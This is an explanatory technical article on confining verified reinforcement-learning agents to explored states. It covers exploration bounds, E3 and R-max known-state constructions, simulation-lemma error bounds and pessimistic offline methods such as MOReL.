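# Confining a verified agent to the explored part of its latent state space

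## Why a proof about an agent stops where its exploration stopped

Confinement, in the study of safe learning agents, means restricting a deployed agent to situations it explored beforehand. An agent here is any system that chooses a series of actions, each of which affects what it encounters next, such as a warehouse robot or a program that runs a building's cooling. The case for confinement rests on a limit of formal proof. Engineers can sometimes prove that an agent will follow a safety rule, but the proof is about a description of the world. If that description came from the agent's own experience, the proof gives little assurance about situations the agent never explored.

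### A robot, its camera and its states

A small robot delivers parcels across a few streets, guided only by a camera. The standard mathematical model of its problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which the process runs in episodes of a fixed number of steps, and each episode starts afresh. For the robot, one episode is one delivery. A policy assigns to every state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. A state is reachable if at least one policy has some chance of arriving there.

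The robot receives camera images rather than its state, and it rarely sees the same image twice because the light changes and people walk past. Still, only a few facts may matter for the next step, such as which corner the robot is on and whether the gate ahead is open. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) studies an idealised form of this situation, the Block Markov decision process, in which a small number of hidden states generate all the observations and no two states can produce the same observation. The second condition is a strong assumption, and it fails if wet tarmac and black ice look the same to the camera.

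A learned encoder turns an image into a latent state, a compact internal description that is in practice a list of unlabeled numbers. A learned world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains both on a fixed collection of recordings, which contain camera images, the robot's actions, and labels for visible failures. Both components extrapolate for anything missing from those recordings.

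### What the proof is about

An agent is verified if a proof or a computed bound shows that, within a stated model of the world, it breaks a stated safety rule with at most a stated probability. A family of approaches known since 2024 as "guaranteed safe AI" splits this job into three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the agent affects the outside world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the agent meets the specification relative to the world model. For the delivery robot, the specification might be that it rolls into the path of a moving car on at most one delivery in a million. The verifier would work through the latent states and their transition probabilities to confirm that figure.

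A proof about the agent holds only relative to its world model, which can be wrong about places the agent never explored. Seo and colleagues give an example in which a simulated car must keep out of two regions, a grey circle and a purple rectangle. Its world model learned from images in which the car never entered the rectangle. When the researchers ran the model forward on steering commands that led into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped out of it and reappeared somewhere safe. A verifier that relied on this model would pass those commands, and its proof would be correct for the model, even though the commands lead the car into the rectangle.

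An engineer might miss this failure because the output was an ordinary latent state of the kind that filled the training data. Good average accuracy does not rule the problem out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, concludes that a world model's safety cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better-calibrated probabilities would not help where the model lacks a variable altogether. For example, if no latent state encodes ice, adjusting the probabilities of the existing states will not make the model represent it.

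When a world model turns out to be wrong while the agent is running, the usual answer is monitoring. *Rethinking World Models* proposes checking during operation whether the model still applies and whether a backup is feasible, with a separate safety filter that accepts, modifies or rejects each action. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and treats verification as continually calibrating the model against the environment, so that a shrinking safety margin triggers more data collection or a revised model. This is more a research direction than a working method. One suggested approach is to accept a new policy only if it improves on the old one under every model consistent with the data, but according to the paper, existing methods of this sort need a great deal of data and do not scale to general state spaces.

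### Ten thousand episodes without a surprise

Samples cannot show when every state has been explored, so we cannot solve the problem by exploring until no unknown states remain. Suppose a state appears in each episode with probability p, independently of the other episodes. Then the probability that n episodes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 10,000, this probability is about 0.37, so a state expected to appear once is missed more than a third of the time.

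The same formula gives an upper limit on p. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing no sighting satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety reviewers use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had. For the robot, p could still be 0.0003 after 10,000 deliveries without a sighting. A fleet that makes a million deliveries could then meet the state 300 times. Lowering the limit to one encounter in a million would take three million deliveries without a sighting, or 164 years at 50 a day. A simulator is faster, but it contains only what its programmers built in. No finite number of episodes without a sighting lowers the limit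 to zero, and *Missing data as data* states that an observed count of zero "cannot be used as evidence of non-existence".

The rule of three also understates the total risk, because it covers only one state that somebody had in mind. There may be many states that nobody listed. Suppose the district has 1,000 unusual situations, each of which occurs in one delivery in 10,000, and never two in the same delivery. After 10,000 deliveries, the robot will have missed about 368 of them. Each of these is rare enough to satisfy the 3/n limit, but together they occur in 3.7% of deliveries. The robot would therefore meet them about 37,000 times in the next million deliveries, compared with the limit of 300 for a single state.

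The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, approximates the total probability of all the classes missing from a sample. It equals s/n, where s is the number of classes that appear exactly once in the sample and n is the sample size. In the example, about 368 situations will have appeared exactly once, and 368/10,000 is again 3.7%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to software testing, with defects as the classes, and call s/n a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect the testers missed. It is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate reached or exceeded the true probability in just 53% of runs. The estimate is also zero whenever every class in the sample has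 appeared at least twice, even if other classes remain undiscovered.

An agent has to visit a state repeatedly to estimate what each action does there, so one visit is too few for the state to count as known. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) define blind-spot mass as the total probability, in deployment, of all states with fewer than some chosen number of examples. In motion-sensor data from wearable devices, under a fine-grained definition of state, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. That figure depends heavily on the definition. On a public dataset of 1,533 short recordings, they got 14 states by distinguishing only the wearer's activity, 44 by adding the tilt of the sensor and 78 by adding the intensity of the movement, and blind-spot mass rose as the definition became finer. How much of the world an agent has explored can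 therefore be measured only after someone defines what counts as one state. For a robot with a camera, the encoder determines this, and it can map different situations to the same state.

### The combination lock

All of these estimates assume that future observations come from the same distribution as the sample, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas state explicitly. Programmers who test software with random inputs also use s/n, but there it measures what the testing tool is likely to hit, not what users will run into. Likewise, an exploring policy and a deployed policy choose different actions, so they visit states at different rates, and a ceiling computed for one does not carry over to the other.

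The same two authors argue that defects hidden behind other defects need no extra allowance, because no more users can meet a hidden defect than get past the one in front of it. This is right for a fixed population of users, but it is not much comfort for an agent, because the deployed policy may be the one that gets past the first defect.

The standard illustration is a combination lock. Langford's *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs* uses a version in which the states form a chain. From each state, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads back to the beginning, and only the last state has an action that gives a reward. Suppose the delivery robot comes to a gate with a six-digit keypad and a courtyard behind it. If it presses keys at random, each try has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the gate. With one try per delivery, the robot has a 99% chance of never reaching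 the courtyard in 10,000 exploratory deliveries. The rule of three then gives a correct upper bound of 0.0003 on the chance of getting in on any one delivery. That bound no longer holds once a customer writes the code on the parcel and the robot enters the courtyard every morning.

Misra and colleagues built a harder lock to test exploration algorithms, with 100 steps and ten actions. At each step the agent is in one of two good states, chosen at random. Each has one right action, and any wrong action puts the agent in a bad state for the rest of the episode. Entering the bad state occasionally earns a small reward, which misleads ordinary learning algorithms. Random actions open this lock with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet for every state, some policy reaches it with probability at least one half. Two widely used learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, failed on locks of more than three steps within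 10 million episodes. With an added bonus for novel observations, they solved locks of 25 steps but not 50. The researchers' own algorithm, HOMER, solved every length they tried.

### What exploration theory assumes

HOMER explores deliberately and can find latent states that random exploration can miss. It works forward one time step at a time. At each step, it uses the transitions collected so far to learn which observations belong to the same latent state, then trains a policy for each latent state to reach it as often as possible. It uses these policies as starting points for exploring the next step. Under the theorem's assumptions, HOMER finds every latent state with high probability, which seems to be the guarantee a verifier needs.

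That result depends heavily on its assumptions, though. Let η(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can reach state s, and let η_min be its minimum over all states. The steepest terms in HOMER's bound on the number of episodes grow with 1/η_min³, so if the hardest state becomes ten times harder to reach, the bound can grow a thousandfold. The user must also supply in advance a lower bound on η_min and an upper bound on the number of distinguishable latent states. Anyone who knows these bounds already knows much of what the exploration was supposed to establish.

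Where no such minimum exists, guarantees of this type lapse, as Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, note. Their algorithm, MusIK, does without the assumption by promising less. It covers only states that some policy can reach with probability at least ε, a number the user picks, and it may "sacrifice" the rest. On paper the price remains steep. The bound on the number of episodes grows with up to the thirteenth power of the number of latent states, so doubling the states can multiply it by about 8,000. (It is a worst-case bound, and MusIK did as well as or better than comparable methods in a validation experiment.)

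Jin and colleagues do the same in the simpler setting where the agent observes its state directly. They call a state δ-significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ, and they ignore the others. In their toy example δ is 10⁻⁵, so they ignore a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes. This is harmless for collecting reward, since no policy can reach such a state often enough to change the average reward much.

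The definition is less clearly suited to safety. Its strength is that it covers all policies, so no deployed policy, however different from the exploring one, can reach an ignored state more often than δ allows. This guarantee is much stronger than the rule of three. But these theorems assume a reward of at most one per step, and harm has no such bound. The limit δ also applies to each state separately, so 10,000 ignored states, each reached with probability just under 10⁻⁵ per episode, could together appear in nearly a tenth of episodes.

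Exploration may cover even the significant states thinly. Jin and colleagues prove that no policy will visit such a state and take a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as this happens in their exploration data, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, the factor is 40,000. The guarantee therefore allows an action that occurred in one of every 40,000 exploratory episodes to occur in every deployed episode.

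The guarantee also requires a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of states, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why no algorithm can avoid this. If exploration visits some state too seldom, planning fails for a reward that puts all its weight on that state. A safety rule is often a reward of this kind, with all its weight on the few states where something goes wrong.

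### Staying inside

Confinement restricts the deployed agent to the region it has explored, so engineers no longer need to find every state. This region consists of known states, roughly those where the agent has tried every action often enough to estimate its outcomes. If a robot has never explored the courtyard behind a gate, for example, the proof doesn't depend on whether the courtyard exists, as long as the robot stays out. Confinement also deals with the mismatch between the exploring and deployed policies, because a policy that never leaves the well-sampled states cannot visit states outside them more often than the exploring policy did.

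The proviso can hold only if a detector can recognise the boundary of the explored region, a controller can keep the agent inside it, and the agent doesn't lose too much performance by staying there. The detector has to work from camera images, using an encoder trained only on data from inside the region. The controller has to allow for chance, since a gust of wind or a passer-by can push the robot into a state it would never have chosen. A robot that avoids every unfamiliar gate will also fail to deliver some parcels.

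## Known states: the construction in the E3 algorithm

The notion of a known state comes from E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), an algorithm from 1998. Kearns and Singh (2002) give the full construction in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They designed E3 for exploration rather than confinement. The agent must learn a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it has to leave the known states whenever something better may lie outside. But to decide when leaving is worthwhile, E3 builds a model of what the agent can achieve by staying, and a safety proof can use the same model.

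The setting is a Markov decision process with N states. Each state has a random payoff whose mean lies between 0 and R_max. The return of a policy is its expected average payoff over T steps, and G_max is the largest possible return. Kearns and Singh also treat a version in which later payoffs count for less. They assume that the agent always observes its current state and that the states are few enough to list in a table.

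### Balanced wandering

At the start, no state is known. In a state it has never visited, the agent takes an arbitrary action. In a state it has visited but does not yet know, it takes the action it has tried least often there. Kearns and Singh call this rule balanced wandering. The agent records the average payoff in each state and, for each action, how often each next state followed. The rule spreads the tries evenly, so a state with enough visits also has enough tries of every action, and E3 then marks it as known.

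Some state must become known after a limited number of steps. Suppose there are ten states, and a state becomes known after 1,000 visits. The agent can take at most 9,990 wandering steps while every state has fewer than 1,000 visits, so at least one state is known by step 9,991. This limit holds wherever the agent wanders, but it doesn't determine which states become known.

In balanced wandering, the agent also tries every action in every state, including dangerous ones such as steering into traffic. For a physical robot, this exploration has to happen in a simulator or on a closed course.

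### The process on the known states

Let S be the set of known states. Kearns and Singh define a smaller decision process on S, the induced process, which keeps every transition between known states and redirects all other transitions from known states to a single extra state. Suppose that at a known corner, driving forward takes the robot to the next corner with probability 0.90, to a known bus stop with probability 0.07 and into an unknown courtyard with probability 0.03. In the induced process, the first two probabilities stay the same, and the robot goes to the extra state with probability 0.03 instead of entering the courtyard. The extra state is absorbing (no action leads out of it) and has a payoff of zero.

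E3 has only an estimate of this process, with observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. The Simulation Lemma gives the accuracy it needs. If every estimated probability and payoff is within α of its true value, and α is of the order of (ε/(N T G_max))², then a policy's T-step return in the estimated process is within ε of its return in the true one. (For average payoffs, the lemma covers policies whose average settles down within T steps.)

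A transition is rare if its probability is at most some small number β. The rare transitions out of any one state have a total probability of at most βN, so the probability that a run of T steps includes one is at most βNT. Such runs barely affect the return, even if their estimated probabilities have large relative errors. For all other transitions, an error of α is at most a fraction α/β of the true probability, so the estimated probability of a run without rare transitions is between (1 − α/β)ᵀ and (1 + α/β)ᵀ times its true probability. Lowering β reduces the first error and raises the second. Kearns and Singh balance them by setting β = √α, which is why the required accuracy contains a square.

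Estimating a probability to within α takes on the order of 1/α² samples, and this squares the requirement again. A state is therefore known once the agent has tried each action there at least

m_known = O((N T G_max/ε)⁴ · Var_max · log(1/δ))

times, where Var_max is the largest variance of any payoff and δ is the permitted probability that the estimates miss the required accuracy. With N = 10, T = 10, G_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression in brackets is 1,000 and its fourth power is 10¹². At one action per second, a trillion tries would take about 31,700 years, and that is for one action in one state. Kearns and Singh made no serious attempt to reduce these worst-case bounds and describe them as too large to show that the algorithm is practical. (The formula should not be taken literally for payoffs with no variance, because the transition probabilities still need samples.)

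### Explore or exploit

By Lemma 7 of the paper, a policy's return in the induced process is never higher than its return in the real one. This is because the two processes are identical inside S, while outside S the induced process gives a payoff of zero and the real payoffs are never negative.

The argument fails if a state outside S can have a negative payoff, such as −10. Kearns and Singh point out that adding a large enough constant to every payoff makes them all non-negative. The zero at the absorbing state then represents the worst possible payoff, so choosing the constant requires knowing how low payoffs can be.

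The Explore or Exploit Lemma applies to any α between 0 and 1 and any known starting state. It guarantees that either some policy in the induced process has a T-step return within α of the best possible in the whole world, or some policy reaches the absorbing state within T steps with probability at least α/G_max, or both.

The proof splits the runs of the best policy for the whole world into those that stay in S and those that leave. The runs that stay earn the same return in the induced process. If the policy's expected return is more than α lower in that process, the runs that leave must contribute at least α to its expected return in the whole world. No run can earn more than G_max, so the probability of leaving is at least α/G_max. With G_max = 1 and α = 0.05, for instance, either staying in S lowers the expected return by at most 0.05, or the agent can leave S at least 5% of the time.

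E3 then uses value iteration, which works backwards from the last step, to compute two plans on the estimated process. The exploitation plan uses the estimated payoffs for known states and a payoff of zero for the absorbing state. The exploration plan uses a payoff of R_max for the absorbing state and zero for every known state, so it is the policy most likely to leave the known states. If the exploitation plan comes within ε/2 of the best possible return, the agent follows it for T steps. Otherwise the agent follows the exploration plan, which reaches an unknown state with probability at least ε/(2G_max), and goes back to wandering when it reaches one.

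This comparison requires the best possible return, which the agent usually doesn't know. Kearns and Singh avoid needing this value by computing the exploration plan first. If even that plan has less than an ε/(2G_max) chance of leaving the known states, the exploitation plan must be nearly optimal.

### From a bound on reward to a bound on harm

A safety proof needs an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The induced process provides one if the absorbing state counts as a violation. Every exit is then a failure, so the proof doesn't require knowing how bad the unexplored states are.

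Fix the policy that the agent will follow, and say that a run fails if it reaches a violation or leaves S within T steps. Let f_t(s) be the probability of failure when the agent is in state s at step t. It equals 1 at the absorbing state and at any known state that violates the rule, and 0 at every other state once the T steps are over. For earlier steps, a verifier averages over the estimated next states:

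f_t(s) = Σ_j P̂(j | s, π(s)) · f_{t+1}(j),

where π(s) is the policy's action in s and P̂ is the estimated probability. The value at the starting state is p, the failure probability according to the estimated model.

A real run that breaks the rule does so either while it is still in S or after it has left. In both cases, the corresponding run in the true induced process counts as a failure. The true probability of a violation is therefore at most the true probability of failure. The remaining step is to compare the true probability of failure with p.

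The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If two distributions are at distance η, one can draw a pair of outcomes, one from each, so that they differ with probability only η. Suppose that every known state-action pair is accurate to within η. Now run the true and the estimated induced process side by side, and draw each pair of next states in this way. As long as the two runs agree, they are in the same state and take the same action, so they separate at the next step with probability at most η. The probability that they separate at any point in T steps is at most 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ, which is no more than Tη. If they never separate, either both fail or neither does. Hence

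true probability of a violation ≤ p + Tη.

With p = 0.001, T = 100 and η = 0.00001, the model's error term Tη is 0.001, so the bound is 0.002, twice the figure the verifier computed. The bound holds only if the model is accurate to within η, which the exploration data can establish only with some confidence 1 − δ.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the compounding formula in terms of the overlap between two distributions, and show by example that the resulting bound on returns cannot be improved. The example also applies to safety. If the model predicts that the agent stays in a safe state forever, but the agent actually enters a violation with probability η at each step, then p is 0 and the true probability is exactly 1 − (1 − η)ᵀ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from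 their result that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model, not from a tighter analysis of the same error.

Extra information about the task can still tighten the bound. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024), which compares probabilistic models that nearly match, replaces the number of steps with the sum of the probabilities that the run is still going at each step. These probabilities come from the model. If the robot has up to 100 steps but finishes after 20 on average, the error term falls from 100η to 20η, and the bound in the example falls to 0.0012.

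The bound p + Tη weakens as runs get longer. At η = 0.00001, it reaches 1 after 100,000 steps and is then useless. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) describes the same problem in continuous time, where the bounds approach 1 exponentially fast although the real difference usually stays much smaller.

Reaching the required accuracy also takes many tries. Learning an arbitrary distribution over X outcomes to within η takes on the order of (X + log(1/δ))/η² samples, a result that *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) uses. For ten possible next states and η = 0.00001, this is about 10¹¹ tries of each action in each state. With T = 100, the target of one violation in a million deliveries would need η below 10⁻⁸ and about 10¹⁷ tries. Predictable transitions need far fewer. If an action has led to the same next state every time, the rule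 of three applies, and 300,000 tries are enough for η = 0.00001 at 95% confidence.

### Staying for an episode and staying for good

A bound of 0.002 per delivery still allows about 2,000 violations in a million deliveries. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) object to such guarantees, which promise safety only with high probability at each step, because a dangerous action becomes certain over a long enough run. They require safety over the whole run and use closed sets of state-action pairs to achieve it. A set is closed if every state that can follow a pair in the set is itself paired with at least one action in the set. An agent that starts in such a set and takes only actions from it never leaves.

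Closure also covers delayed danger. A tightrope walker who has just lost balance is not yet hurt, but no remaining action can prevent the fall. A set that contains this state cannot be both closed and free of dangerous actions.

Since samples cannot rule out a rare way of leaving the set, Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability τ. If τ is 0.01, the probability of not seeing a given possible outcome in 1,000 tries is at most about 0.00004. They also give the agent a safe set to start from, because without prior knowledge even its first step could be dangerous. Under these strong assumptions, the probability of leaving the set is zero, no matter how long the agent runs.

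Other verification methods accept a small probability of leaving the explored states and assume the worst outcome if that happens. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019), in *Of Cores*, call a set of states a core if, under every policy, the probability of leaving it is below a chosen ε. They give the example of an aircraft whose computer may suffer a hazardous bit flip from cosmic radiation, with probability 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. An analyst can assume that every such bit flip ends in a crash, leave out the complicated recovery procedure and still get a very precise answer.

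Confinement is a weaker requirement than a core, because only the deployed policy has to stay inside the explored part, but the proof then covers only policies that the verifier has checked. The aircraft analyst also has a model of the recovery procedure and skips analysing it only to save effort, whereas the robot's engineers have no model of the courtyard.

### R-max and the value of the unknown

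*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses almost the same construction to encourage exploration. In its model, every unknown state-action pair leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward at every step. The agent computes one optimal policy for this model and follows it. If the policy stays among the known pairs, where the model is accurate, the return is close to the best possible. If the policy heads for the fictitious state, the agent reaches an unknown pair in the real environment and learns about it. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose explicitly between two plans, as it does in E3. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz) calls the fictitious state the "Garden of Eden".

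R-max marks individual state-action pairs as known, which suits confinement better than E3's known states. In E3, a state becomes known only after the agent has tried every action there, including the dangerous ones. With known pairs, engineers can leave "steer into traffic" untried, and the safety calculation then treats that action as an exit.

The methods differ mainly in the value they give the absorbing state:

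| Method | Absorbing state | Known states |
|---|---|---|
| E3, exploitation plan | Payoff of 0 | Estimated payoffs |
| E3, exploration plan | Payoff of R_max | Payoff of 0 |
| R-max | Payoff of R_max | Estimated payoffs |
| Confinement | Counts as a violation | Estimated payoffs, with a limit on p |

Confinement keeps only the exploit half of E3. (E4, a later variant, keeps exploring but adds a plan for returning to known states.) That half also needs a change, because E3 counts leaving S only as lost reward. Suppose one policy averages a reward of 0.5 per step and never leaves S, while another averages 0.9 per step but has a 20% chance of leaving. The second still averages at least 0.72 in the induced process, so E3 selects it. A confined agent must either choose among policies whose failure probability p is below a set limit or receive a heavy penalty for leaving, as it does on entering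 the HALT state in MOReL, a method for learning from fixed data.

The Explore or Exploit Lemma also gives a condition under which staying in S loses little return. If no policy can leave S within T steps with probability above q, then the best policy in the induced process comes within q·G_max of the best possible return. The converse does not hold, because an exit that is easy to reach may not lead to a higher return.

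Brafman and Tennenholtz also reduce the visit count. Their version of the Simulation Lemma requires an accuracy proportional to ε/(N T R_max), without the square, and their visit threshold grows as (4N T R_max/ε)³. With the numbers above, this gives 6.4 × 10¹⁰ tries instead of about 10¹².

Experiments use far lower thresholds. Szita and Lőrincz report results for E3 and R-max on RiverSwim, a six-state test problem in which the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, so no state can have been visited more than 5,000 times. Both algorithms collected about 3.0 million in reward, compared with 3.2 million for the best method in the comparison. The experimenters had tuned both algorithms' parameters for performance. This is reasonable when the goal is to collect reward, since a poor estimate loses some reward and further experience can correct it.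 A safety bound can't tolerate such errors, because the verifier's p + Tη is wrong if the threshold is too low for the claimed η.

### Known states without a table

A delivery robot's position varies continuously, so the robot may never visit exactly the same state twice. *Exploration in Metric State Spaces* (Kakade, Kearns and Langford, 2003) adapts E3 to this situation in an algorithm called metric-E3. The user supplies a measure of distance between state-action pairs, and a pair is known once the agent has at least m experiences within distance α of it. The algorithm checks whether a pair is known when a plan reaches it, instead of keeping a list of known pairs. If no action is known at the next state, the algorithm redirects the plan to an absorbing state.

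The method relies on the Local Modeling Assumption, which says that some procedure, given m nearby experiences, can predict the next state with errors that sum to at most α over all possible outcomes. One example is an agent with a vision sensor in a maze. The distance between two points is zero if there is a clear line of sight between them and infinite otherwise. One look is then enough to predict the result of moving around a room, so m is 1.

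The amount of exploration now depends on the covering number instead of the number of states. The covering number is roughly the number of neighbourhoods of size α needed to cover the whole space. In the maze, it is the largest number of points that can be placed out of sight of one another, which may be a few dozen even though the maze contains infinitely many positions. The agent meets at most m times the covering number of unknown pairs. When m = 1, this is because each unknown pair lies farther than α from every pair before it, and only a limited number of pairs can be that far apart.

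The bound p + Tη also carries over. Kakade and colleagues prove a new Simulation Lemma because the original depended on the number of states. In the new lemma, the absolute differences between the probabilities of complete T-step paths sum to at most αT. Total variation is half this sum, so α corresponds to 2η and the error is again Tη.

The weak point for safety is the distance measure, which the user has to supply and the algorithm does not test. Under the line-of-sight measure, a patch of black ice across the street counts as known as soon as the robot can see it. Kakade and colleagues also describe a measure that adds ordinary distance, which shortens the range of predictions, but a patch of ice one metre away would still count as known. The covering number can also be a problem because it may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Henaff (2019) notes in *Explicit Explore-Exploit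 Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*. Dividing each side of a cube into ten gives 1,000 cells in three dimensions and 10³⁰ in 30 dimensions.

Henaff replaces distance with disagreement between models. The theoretical version of the algorithm, DREEM, starts with a large collection of candidate models that must include the true one. It looks for a policy on which two of the remaining models make clearly different predictions. At least one must be wrong somewhere along that policy, so the agent follows it, compares the predictions with what happens, and discards the models that fit badly. When no policy produces enough disagreement, the agent picks any surviving model and exploits it.

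The number of episodes depends on the rank of a table that lists the error of each model under each policy, not on the number of states. This rank is low when the errors follow a few common patterns, and in a world with finitely many states it is at most the number of states.

DREEM's surviving models could be used to define which state-action pairs are known, although DREEM does not mark individual states as known. If all the surviving models agree to within η on a pair, and the true model is among them, then each is within η of the true model on that pair. A confined agent could treat any pair on which they disagree by more than η as an exit, and the bound p + Tη would hold without any distance measure.

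DREEM is too slow for most problems because it has to go through all the candidate models. Henaff's practical version, Neural-E3, trains a small ensemble of neural networks that differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. On one exploration problem, a noisy combination lock with small, misleading rewards, Neural-E3 was the only one of four methods to find the best solution for longer locks. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, it needed fewer than 300 episodes, compared with about 1,200 for a standard learning algorithm.

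The true model may not be among these few networks, however, so their agreement no longer guarantees accuracy. Henaff notes that all the networks may wrongly agree about a part of the world that the agent has not explored. In practice, ensembles of four to eight networks varied enough for exploration to succeed. But the experiments measured reward, and an exploring agent can fail to recognize many places as unfamiliar and still find a good policy. A confined agent that relies on agreement would treat those places as known, and the verifier would include the networks' shared mistake in its proof.

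## Pessimism: planning from fixed data as if the unknown were bad

E3 and R-max collect their own data by sending the agent into unknown states. The engineers of a delivery robot may have only recordings from human drivers or earlier controllers, because trying untested actions on the street would be dangerous or expensive. Offline reinforcement learning computes a policy from such a fixed dataset, without further trials. Since no new data can correct a wrong guess about an action missing from the recordings, many offline methods use pessimism, which means planning as if every unknown state or action had a bad outcome.

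### How a planner finds the errors in its model

The simplest offline method fits a world model to the recordings and searches for the policy with the highest predicted return. A model fitted to limited data overestimates the return of some actions and underestimates that of others. The search tends to choose the overestimated actions, a problem called model exploitation.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that this happens even in a problem with one state and one decision. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other action gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.25. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of ten others. The probability that at least one of the ten gave 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, and a planner that compares averages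 then chooses an action that did. A larger dataset does not necessarily help. For every size from 500 upwards, there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data on average and the planner still loses almost 0.3 in expected reward.

The search can exploit more errors in longer tasks. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) tested the simple method on recordings from four simulated walking and hopping robots. The method often matched the best earlier offline methods, but on three robots its real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement.

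### MOReL: sending unknown actions to a halt state

MOReL prevents this with almost the same process on known states that E3 uses, and works in four steps:

1. It fits a world model to the recordings.
2. An unknown state-action detector labels each pair of state and action. A pair is known if the model's next-state probabilities are guaranteed to be within total variation distance α of the true ones. Otherwise it is unknown, even if the model happens to be right there.
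3. MOReL builds a pessimistic process, in which every unknown pair leads to an absorbing state, HALT, that costs κ at every step.
4. A planner looks for the best policy in this process.

If the fitted model predicts a shortcut behind a gate that the robot never drove through in the recordings, the gate now leads to HALT, so the planner no longer favors the shortcut.

The detector in the experiments can't guarantee any particular α because, like Neural-E3, it relies on agreement among neural networks. It labels a pair unknown if the predictions of any two of its four networks differ by more than a tuned threshold.

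### What the pessimistic plan guarantees

The theory counts later rewards for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real world and J_p(π) its return in the pessimistic process. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and κ equals R_max, so HALT is as bad as any real state can be. Theorem 1 of the paper then gives two inequalities for every policy:

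J_p(π) ≤ J(π) + Δ

J_p(π) ≥ J(π) − Δ − (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · E[γᵀ]

Here T is the hitting time, the step at which π first takes an unknown action in the real world. If this never happens, T is infinite and γᵀ is zero. The term Δ collects the model's errors:

Δ = (2R_max/(1 − γ)) · D₀ + (2γR_max/(1 − γ)²) · α,

where D₀ is the total variation distance between the true and the estimated distribution of starting states.

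The first inequality means that a policy's real return is at least its planned return minus Δ, however little of the world the recordings cover. The second limits how far the planned return can fall below the real return, and its hitting-time term accounts for the shortfall caused by treating everything unknown as bad.

Three facts limit how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best possible one. The chosen policy's real return is at least its planned return minus Δ. Its planned return is at least as high as the best policy's, because the planner picked it (an imperfect planner adds its own error). The best policy's planned return is below its real return by at most the amount in the second inequality. The limit therefore depends on the hitting time of the best policy, not of the policy the robot will follow.

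With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, and the factor 2R_max/(1 − γ) is 200. If the best policy first reaches the unknown at step 100, the hitting-time term is 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73, which is more than a third of the range of returns. If it first reaches the unknown at step 500, the term is about 1.3.

Small errors in the model also have a large effect on Δ. Its second part is 19,800α, so α must be about 0.00005 or less to keep that part below 1. The errors compound as they do in the bound p + Tη, with about 99 effective steps in place of T.

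Some loss is unavoidable for any offline method. Let ε be the share of its discounted time that the best policy spends on pairs missing from the data. For small ε, Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which every policy computed from the data falls short of the best by at least

R_max · ε / (4(1 − γ)² · log(1/(1 − γ))).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.54. Their upper bound on MOReL's loss, with unlimited data and a perfect planner, is 2R_max · ε/(1 − γ)², or 20. MOReL is nearly optimal in the sense that the two expressions match up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, but here they differ by a factor of 37.

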